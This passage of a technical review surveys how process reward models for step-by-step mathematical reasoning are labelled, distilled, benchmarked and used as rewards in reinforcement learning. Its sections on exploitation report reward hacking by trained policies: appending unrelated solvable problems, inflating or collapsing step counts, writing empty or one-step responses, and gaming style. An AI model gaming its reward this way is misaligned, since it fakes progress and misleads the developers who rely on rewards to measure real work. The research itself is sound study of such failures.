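A developer of PRMs could copy this by having an answer-blind judge mark the steps and using the outcome only to accept or reject the result. But rejection can also bring the outcome into the labels. Liu and Wang filter by the very thing their students should predict, while the outcome of a trace is only a proxy for the validity of its steps. Take the blind judges in the physics experiment, who missed the error in 36% of wrong-answer traces and 48% of flawed right-answer ones, and assume that they place every error they notice correctly. If the developer keeps a trace only when the verdict matches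 the outcome, the share of positive labels for a wrong step of value $V$ becomes

$$\frac{0.48\,V}{0.48\,V + 0.64\,(1-V)}.$$

The table compares this with no filter, and with a rule that rejects only the wrong-answer traces in which the judge found no error.

| Which traces stay | Wrong step that ends well 5% of the time | Wrong step that ends well 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.37 | 0.47 |
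| Verdict matches outcome | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| All except wrong-answer traces without a flag | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Changing the judge's verdicts to match the outcomes corrects the labels of errors that lead to a wrong answer, but it makes the labels of errors that don't wrong, even though the judge never saw an answer. The last rule is better because it relies only on the safe inference that a wrong answer implies a wrong step. It keeps everything the judge found in traces with right answers, but it can't add anything there, and it still requires a correct answer key.

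### Hindsight labels for a forecast

In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a student model to judge each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. The agents search the web, work in a command line or write software. An action is "critical" if it closes a key gap on the way to a solution, "exploratory" if it usefully reduces uncertainty, and "noisy" if it leads nowhere. The training labels come from a strong teacher model, which is deliberately given a complete successful run and classifies every action by what came of it. The student gets only the proposed action and the history up to that point.

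This is the same mismatch as before, but here the developers want the average label. They define a good action by its expected contribution to the task, and the best forecast from the present is an average over possible futures. Hindsight is the natural source of labels for a value model but not for a PRM, because the validity of a step doesn't depend on later events. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, but in hindsight it looks like a critical step because it gives the correct answer, 1/4.

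Sun and colleagues also required the annotating model to write explanations with forward-looking reasoning, and a filter removed any that used information from after the action. This keeps the student from citing events it can't have seen. The label still comes from hindsight, so the reasoning may not be what justifies it.

On 3,000 test decisions, the trained model reached an F1 of 70.5% averaged over the three labels, compared with 59.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the general models. The test labels came from a similar annotation process, which favours a model trained on its output. Results on real tasks are better evidence. When the model also replaced the actions it judged noisy, average scores over six benchmarks were 3.2 to 6.7 points higher than with the strongest alternative, though some of that gain came from the replacements. All the annotated runs succeeded, so the student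 learns what an action contributes in successful runs and may overrate actions that usually lead to failure.

### When a student beats its teacher

The 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues released scored 73.5 on *ProcessBench*, while its judge, a model with ten times as many parameters, scored 61.2. The 72-billion-parameter version of the PRM scored 78.3.

This can happen without any extra information. If a judge's mistakes on similar steps are partly random, the student learns the judge's average verdict on those steps, and applying a threshold to that average works like a majority vote. Rahman and colleagues may have seen this effect when they trained a student on single verifications by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and it scored 61.8. The student started as a copy of that model, which scores 52.2 with the benchmark's standard prompt. Their own prompt includes worked examples, so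 part of the gain may come from better instructions.

Averaging can also make a student worse than its judge. If the judge flags a certain kind of error 40% of the time, the student's score for such steps approaches 0.6, and with a threshold of 0.5 it accepts all of them. This may partly explain why the Qwen student trained only on the judge's labels scored 46.5. On OlympiadBench, the judge located 38.7% of first errors and that student located 24.7%. But on GSM8K the judge located 62.8% and the student 44.0%, so averaging can't fully explain the gap. The student was also a much smaller model and had to score steps without generating any text.

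The released PRM's judge did not see the final answer, so outcome information entered only through the Monte Carlo labels used in consensus filtering. These labels normally mark an error somewhere in a wrong-answer trace, because no continuation of its last line can reach the correct answer. If the judge marked no error in such a trace, the two sources disagreed and the filter removed it. The filter therefore kept the judge's most obvious misses out of the student's training data, along with many error flags placed on the wrong step. In right-answer traces, the filter worked more like the middle row of the acceptance table.

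The outcomes' share of the 12 points is unknown. Filtering hardly changed the score on 860,000 traces, so the large jump came with the bigger collection of 3 million. More Monte Carlo labels can't explain the jump on their own, since unfiltered ones gave a score of about 40 at both scales. But Zhang and colleagues don't report a student trained on the judge's labels for all 3 million traces, so the effect of the extra outcome information can't be separated from that of the judge's extra verdicts. The student also started from a model specialised in mathematics, while its judge was a general model.

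## What the trained models detect, miss and reward

A PRM can score well on *ProcessBench* as a whole and still do badly on the 521 traces that reach the correct answer despite an error. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues published results for eleven PRMs on these traces alone. Eight of the PRMs each located the error in fewer than 30% of cases, averaged over the benchmark's four parts. The other three were the student trained on human labels (38.2%), the 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on consensus-filtered labels (53.9%), and the 72-billion-parameter version of that PRM (58.1%).

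These averages weight each part equally, although GSM8K has only 7 such traces and Omni-MATH has 259, so one GSM8K trace moves a PRM's average by 3.6 points. Skywork-PRM-7B averaged 27.8%, but about half of that came from locating the error in 4 of the 7 GSM8K traces. Over all 521 traces, it located 86 errors, or 17%. The larger Qwen model located the error in only 2 of the 7 GSM8K traces, but in 66% of all 521.

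The published figures also show whether a PRM does worse when the final answer is right. Half of the traces in each part end in a wrong answer, so subtracting the errors in right-answer traces from the totals gives the rate for wrong-answer traces. The table averages both rates over MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. It leaves out GSM8K, which has only 7 right-answer traces with errors.

| PRM | Errors located, right answer | Errors located, wrong answer |
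|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, *Math-Shepherd* labels | 5.0% | 11.5% |
| *Math-Shepherd* model | 13.7% | 16.1% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 18.0% | 26.8% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 22.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen student, human labels | 36.6% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, filtered labels | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, filtered labels | 67.9% | 69.5% |

The students trained on human or filtered labels do almost as well on right-answer traces as on wrong-answer ones. The Qwen student trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels finds errors less than half as often when the answer is right, as expected from a model that partly estimates value. EurusPRM-Stage2 (an implicit PRM) and Skywork-PRM-7B also score eight or nine points lower on right-answer traces. The original *Math-Shepherd* model's score drops little, but it finds few errors in either kind of trace.

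The small gap for the filtered models fits the earlier suggestion that they learned to recognise such errors from wrong-answer traces. Their judge was answer-blind, so the natural comparison is a student trained on an answer-aware judge's labels. Rahman and colleagues trained such a student but reported only its overall F1, so the size of its gap is unknown.

The Qwen models remain a strong baseline. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the best overall result on *ProcessBench*, although the paper's own method did better on the MATH part. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which a program infers without anyone checking the steps, had a very low F1.

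*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) introduces a newer benchmark in which judges can't use the final answer to choose between responses. It starts from easy questions about images that several models all answer correctly. A model inserts one process error into a response without changing the final answer, and a judge must prefer the version without the error. Some of the inserted errors are only spelling mistakes or inconsistent units, so a low score wouldn't always mean that a judge accepts bad reasoning.

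### What best-of-N selection hides

Best-of-N selection gives full credit for any solution with the right answer, so it can reward a PRM for missing errors. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the marble problem. Two reach the right answer, 1/4, by invalidly cancelling the sixes, and the other six reach wrong answers. A PRM that scores the cancelling as correct picks 1/4 and gets full credit, while a PRM that marks it as an error may give its top score to a wrong answer with a subtler mistake and get no credit.

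This situation should be more common on hard problems, where right answers more often rest on flawed steps. Zhang and colleagues had people check right-answer solutions from the model they used for best-of-8 selection, and found the same rise in process errors from GSM8K to Omni-MATH that *ProcessBench* shows. They also compared students trained on Monte Carlo, judge and human labels. The better a student was at finding errors behind right answers, the worse it did in best-of-8 selection.

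The problem is easier to see in an outcome reward model (ORM), which gives one score to a whole solution. Zhang and colleagues obtained a score for every step from one such model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, by feeding it each prefix of a solution separately.

| Method | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.2% | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (ORM) | 68.9% | 38.9 |
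| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3% | 78.3 |
| Any of the eight is right | 74.7% | |

The two 72-billion-parameter models differ by 0.4 points in best-of-8 accuracy and by 39 points in finding errors. A developer who looked only at best-of-8 accuracy would conclude that step labels have almost no benefit. That conclusion is fine if the only aim is to return right answers, but it is wrong if someone will read the working or train another model on it.

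### Step scores that act like outcome scores

If a system ranks solutions by the product or minimum of their step scores, the lowest score has the most influence. For four of the open PRMs (both EurusPRMs, Skywork-PRM-7B and the *Math-Shepherd* model), the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses. The final step usually states the answer, so the ranking of those responses depended mainly on the answer, much as it would with an ORM. The share was far lower for the two Qwen PRMs.

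Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores at the final step to choosing PRMs by their best-of-N results, which favours models that judge the answer. The Monte Carlo labels are probably another cause. They estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer, and this estimate becomes more certain as a solution proceeds and is zero after a wrong final answer. A PRM trained on these labels should therefore give a wrong solution its lowest score at the end, even if it wasn't chosen for its best-of-N results.

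The same property explains why the last score alone works best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. If a value model scores a sound solution to a hard problem 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.98, multiplying the four gives 0.26, which counts the initial difficulty several times. If the scores were separate estimates that each step is valid, a 0.5 would be reason to distrust the whole solution, and the product or minimum would be the right score to use. The choice mattered little for the unsupervised PRM in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, where the last score and the product gave average accuracies within one point of each other for all four solution-writing models tested.

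A PRM trained only on outcomes can turn completely into an ORM. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a chain of reasoning is wrong if any step is wrong. Its model gives each prefix a probability $p_t$ of containing an error, and the first version used the highest $p_t$ to predict whether the final answer was wrong. During training, the model soon made useful predictions only for the last prefix and gave all the earlier ones a trivial value. This was enough to minimise the loss because the last prefix contains the whole solution.

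To prevent the collapse, Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted sum:

$$\hat p = \frac{p_1 e^{p_1/\alpha} + \cdots + p_T e^{p_T/\alpha}}{e^{p_1/\alpha} + \cdots + e^{p_T/\alpha}}.$$

Prefixes with higher error probabilities get more weight, but every prefix gets some. For example, suppose a four-step solution has an error in step 3 and a wrong answer, and $\alpha = 0.5$. If the model's error probabilities for the four prefixes are 0, 0, 0 and 1, then $\hat p$ is 0.71. If they are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which matches where the error occurs, $\hat p$ is 0.88 and the loss is lower. Error probabilities of 1 from the first step onwards would lower the loss on this solution further, but sound first steps also appear in solutions with right answers, where a high $p_1$ raises the loss.

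Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough $\alpha$ and under a mild condition on the data, the true prefix labels minimise the expected loss. The proof assumes that a solution is labelled "wrong" exactly when it contains an error. In their main experiments, however, the label records only whether the final answer is wrong. The marble trace therefore counts as free of errors, and training lowers the error probability of the prefix that ends with cancelling the sixes. The weighted sum helps to locate errors that make the final answer wrong, but not errors that leave it correct.

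### A PRM as the reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a PRM's mistakes can change the policy, the model that writes the solutions. *SPARK* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of *ScalePRM*, tested its two step-vote students as reward models in this setting. Both students learned from an answer-blind judge, so neither the labels nor the rewards used a reference answer.

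The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which first learned from 113,000 worked examples to put each step and the final answer in marked sections. It then wrote 16 solutions to each of 17,000 problems, and GRPO raised the probability of those with higher rewards. These are the average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks, first for the policy's most likely solution to each problem and then over 16 sampled solutions per problem.

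| Reward | One solution | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| PRM, verdicts only | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| PRM with rationales | 47.4% | 45.2% |

The policy scored 34.5% before reinforcement learning. Two of the six benchmarks have 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises those scores by 3.3 points. But the rationale-writing PRM led the answer checker by about the same margin in both columns, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The PRM that gave verdicts without rationales scored roughly the same as the checker.

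Random rewards produced no improvement, so the gains didn't come from training on just any signal. Rewarding the most common answer among the 16 solutions worked at first, but after 150 training steps the policy had learned to repeat the same wrong answer every time.

The 47.4% result came from using the PRM's final yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution as the reward. The PRM checked the steps before reaching that verdict, but the policy got the same credit for every token. Rahman and colleagues also tried using the step verdicts directly. The best version, "selective advantage", withholds credit from steps marked wrong in a successful solution and blame from steps marked correct in a failed one. On three of the benchmarks it averaged 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict and 38% for the answer checker.

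Labels on solutions that reach the correct answer despite an error would matter most under selective advantage. If the PRM passed the marble solution as a whole but marked step 3 wrong, the policy would not be encouraged to cancel sixes. An answer checker would reward that step along with the others, and so would selective advantage if the labels had taught the PRM to accept it.

### How policies exploited the PRM

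Rahman and colleagues found three ways in which policies raised their reward without solving more problems:

- **Solution appending.** The policy attempted the given problem and then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case it failed a question about a woman's walking speed, appended a matrix multiplication, and got the full reward of 1. With both PRMs the reward reached 1 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the MATH test problems fell to almost zero. Requiring a single marked answer with nothing after it stopped this.
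- **Step inflation.** One reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of correct steps. A failed solution with one wrong step in ten earns $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$ from that part, but splitting easy calculations until it has twenty steps raises this to 0.38. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39 during training. Selective advantage also invited inflation when it had no penalty for extra steps, because the PRM found few of the errors in very long solutions.
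- **Step reduction.** Another reward divided the credit for each correct step by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a solution written as a single step could earn 1. The policy learned to put everything into one step.

In the first case, the PRM judged the wrong problem. In the other two, the formula for combining its verdicts rewarded manipulating the number of steps, which even perfect step labels wouldn't have fixed.

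In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between reward and accuracy when they trained policies on PRM scores alone. Rewards rose above 0.9 on competition problems while accuracy stayed below 4%. They attribute about 43% of the gain in reward to style. With a Skywork PRM, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning, and with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B it wrote very little, leaving few steps to fault. The policy had few correct solutions to learn from because it had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were hard, so a stronger one might have done better.

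### Exploitation depends on the labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* isolates the effect of the labels by comparing its unsupervised model, uPRM, with sPRM, which has the same base model and architecture and learned from the same PRM800K traces, but with the human labels. Each model then supplied rewards through a method that scores a solution by approximately its lowest step score.

When sPRM, the PRM trained on human labels, supplied the reward, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. With uPRM, both models finished the planned 532 iterations without signs of exploitation. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3% on three benchmarks with uPRM, compared with 52.6% when the reward came from an answer checker. The smaller model averaged 47.3% with uPRM and 43.2% with the answer checker.

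A third policy, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, exploited both PRMs. Its training collapsed at around iteration 30 with sPRM and around iteration 100 with uPRM, and the two runs produced different outputs. To find out why, the researchers trained another PRM on uPRM's labels with ordinary supervised training.

| PRM | Labels | Training method | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
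| sPRM | Human | Supervised | Empty or nearly empty responses |
| uPRM | The model's own probabilities | Reinforcement learning | One correct opening step, then nothing |
| uPRM-SFT | uPRM's verdicts | Supervised | A full solution written as one long step |

The empty responses disappeared when the labels changed and the training method stayed the same, so the researchers conclude that the labels mainly determine the kind of exploitation. This is good evidence about one dataset and one policy, but it doesn't establish which feature of the human labels caused the empty responses.

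The PRM is right to accept a valid opening step. When asked for the values of $n$ with $|2n-7| = 3$, the policy wrote that $2n-7$ must be 3 or −3 and stopped. This earned a reward of 0.99 because the step is valid and the reward didn't require the policy to finish. A value model would at least detect that a response ending there has no answer. Step labels should measure validity, but validity alone is an incomplete goal for a policy.

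As a remedy, the researchers added an answer check to 10% of the training data. It neither reliably improved accuracy nor delayed exploitation, and with sPRM the 1.5-billion-parameter policy collapsed earlier than without it. They suggest that a larger share or a different weight might work better. A developer who used reference answers to label the steps already has the answers and could check every solution. This would withhold the outcome reward from empty and unfinished responses, but it wouldn't penalise a flawed solution with the right answer.

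### Using the teacher without a student

In *CLIFF*, Han and colleagues use the teacher directly, rather than a student, to locate the first mistake in each failed solution during reinforcement learning. If the teacher's own solution fails the answer check, they use ordinary GRPO rewards for that problem.

Suppose half of a policy's solutions to a problem are right. GRPO gives every token of a right solution an advantage of +1 and every token of a wrong one −1. Cliff changes the −1 to 0 for tokens before the first mistake. If all solutions have equal length and the first mistake in each wrong one comes halfway through, the average over all tokens is 0.25. Cliff subtracts this average, so tokens in right solutions get 0.75, those before the first mistake in wrong solutions get −0.25, and the remaining tokens get −1.25. The policy still learns to avoid wrong solutions, but Cliff penalizes their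 sound beginnings much less than GRPO does.

The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. GRPO with only the answer checker reached 61.7%.

| Feedback from the teacher | SOTA teacher | Qwen3-32B | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict per solution | 62.4% | 61.2% | 62.0% |
| First mistake, with checked teacher solutions | 65.7% | 64.6% | 63.7% |
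| First mistake, with unchecked teacher solutions | 64.9% | 62.7% | 62.4% |

Almost all of the gain came from locating the mistake, since a single verdict per solution did little better than the answer checker. Feedback from Gemma3-27B helped even though the model had put many errors in the wrong place in the earlier judge test, so the location didn't have to be exact.

The gains were smaller for a second policy, Phi-4-mini. On mathematics, GRPO reached 49.8% and Cliff reached between 50.9% and 51.7%. On coding problems with the strongest teacher, locating the mistake worked no better than a single verdict, and both reached 24.9%.

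The reference answer helped most with weaker teachers. Without it, the policy learned from some incorrect teacher solutions, and Phi-4-mini's accuracy with Gemma3-27B as teacher fell to 48.3%, below ordinary GRPO. With the strongest teacher, removing the reference answer lowered each policy's accuracy by less than a point.

Cliff can also reward the wrong behavior if its parameter $\lambda$ is set too high. This parameter adds positive credit for the sound beginning of a failed solution. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the average length from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens and lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 64.0%, apparently because the policy earned more credit by writing extra safe steps before attempting the hard part. Han and colleagues therefore set $\lambda$ to 0. They also treat solutions that exceed the length limit as wrong from the first token.

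Cliff does little about right answers with bad reasoning. It locates the first mistake only in solutions that count as failures, and every token of a solution that counts as correct gets the same credit. A flawed solution with the right answer can lose credit only if the teacher rejects it outright. The teacher sometimes does, which is one reason it agreed with the answer checker on only 85–90% of solutions during training.

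### What distillation gains

A rough calculation shows how much computation a student saves. The cost grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Suppose a solution has 1,500 tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher reads it beside a reference solution of the same length and writes 2,000 tokens of analysis. In billions of parameters times tokens, the comparison is

$$32 \times 5{,}000 = 160{,}000 \quad \text{against} \quad 7 \times 1{,}500 = 10{,}500$$

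for a 7-billion-parameter student that only reads the solution. The teacher needs about 15 times as much computation, and it takes longer still because it must write its tokens one after another. One pass over the training problems in *SPARK* produces 272,000 solutions to score, so the difference adds up quickly.

The saving is smaller for the kind of student that worked best as a reward. A 14-billion-parameter student that reads 1,500 tokens and writes a 2,000-token rationale needs 49,000 of the same units, a little under a third of what the teacher needs. It also has to write its tokens one by one. A fast student that only outputs scores is still attractive for best-of-N selection over millions of solutions. Calling the teacher may be practical for a short reinforcement learning run, and it avoids having to label a dataset and train a student.

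Both the student and the teacher normally stay fixed during reinforcement learning, so a policy could exploit either one. The student is probably easier to exploit because it learned from complete solutions by earlier models, and that data contained nothing like an empty response or a second problem after the answer. A general model that writes an analysis is more likely to notice that a response doesn't address the question. If it also sees the reference answer, it can reject an empty response immediately. In Cliff's training runs, the first mistake moved to about the middle of failed solutions and then stayed there, with no sign of runaway exploitation.

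The evidence for this comparison is indirect. Rahman and colleagues didn't use their judge, Qwen3-32B, as a reward, and Han and colleagues used the same model as a teacher but with different policies and problems. Training one policy with a judge and another with that judge's student would show how much accuracy and robustness the developer gives up for speed.

### Agreement among models

A developer who only wants to select a right answer may need neither a teacher nor a student. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, July 2026) proposes having several different models solve the problem once each and selecting the answer that most of them give. The models never read the candidate solutions or one another's work.

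In the main test, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and every method chose among them. The jury consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Method | MATH, 500 problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of the 12 answers | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
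| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.3% |
| AceMath-72B-RM (ORM) | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| ThinkPRM-14B (writes rationales) | 93.6% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 26.8% |
| Jury | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
| Any of the 12 is right | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

The jury's lead over the three PRMs on MATH is statistically significant, but its leads over AceMath on MATH and over the larger Qwen PRM on GPQA are not. The comparison also favours the jury because it uses fresh solutions from three other strong models, while each reward model has only the 12 candidates. Some of the jury's lead may therefore come from the strength of those models. Liu acknowledges that when the jury's members are very unequal, the vote doesn't beat the strongest member.

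Using different models still has an advantage over repeated attempts by the same one. On AIME 2024, taking the most common of 32 answers from one model scored 43.3%, while four different models with one attempt each scored 70.0%. The 70.0% exceeds the table's 56.7% because the jury could return its own answer instead of choosing among the 12. Liu attributes the advantage to different models making less correlated errors, so their wrong answers are more scattered.

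Agreement fails when all the models make the same mistake. Liu derives a formula for how often this happens. Let $a$ be the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of two models, and $s$ the chance that a mistaken model gives the most tempting wrong answer. For $M$ models, with $k = 1/\rho - 1$, the probability that all of them give that answer is

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}.$$

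The product is the probability that every model is wrong, and $s^M$ is the probability that they then all choose the tempting answer. For four models with $a = 0.7$ and $s = 0.5$, the result would be about 0.05% if their errors were independent. With $\rho = 0.5$, close to the 0.47 that Liu measured between models from different families, it is about 0.8%, or 15 times as high.

Four models shared a wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH problems and 3.0% of GPQA questions. Many of the shared errors on GPQA came from following a common convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another. When the jury was unanimous, it was right 99.5% of the time on MATH but only 76.9% on GPQA.

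A jury needs several full solutions per problem, but starting with two models and calling the other two only if the first two disagree reduces the number. On MATH, this took an average of 2.2 calls per problem and reached 95.6%.

The jury beats PRMs on a measure that doesn't depend on the steps, and the jury doesn't check them either. If all four models solved the marble problem correctly and agreed on 1/4, the system could still return the solution that cancels the sixes. The jury can't locate an error or reward one step more than another, but it could provide a provisional reference answer for problems that have none. If the models agreed on a wrong answer, it would mislead an answer-aware judge that relied on it, just as a faulty answer key would.
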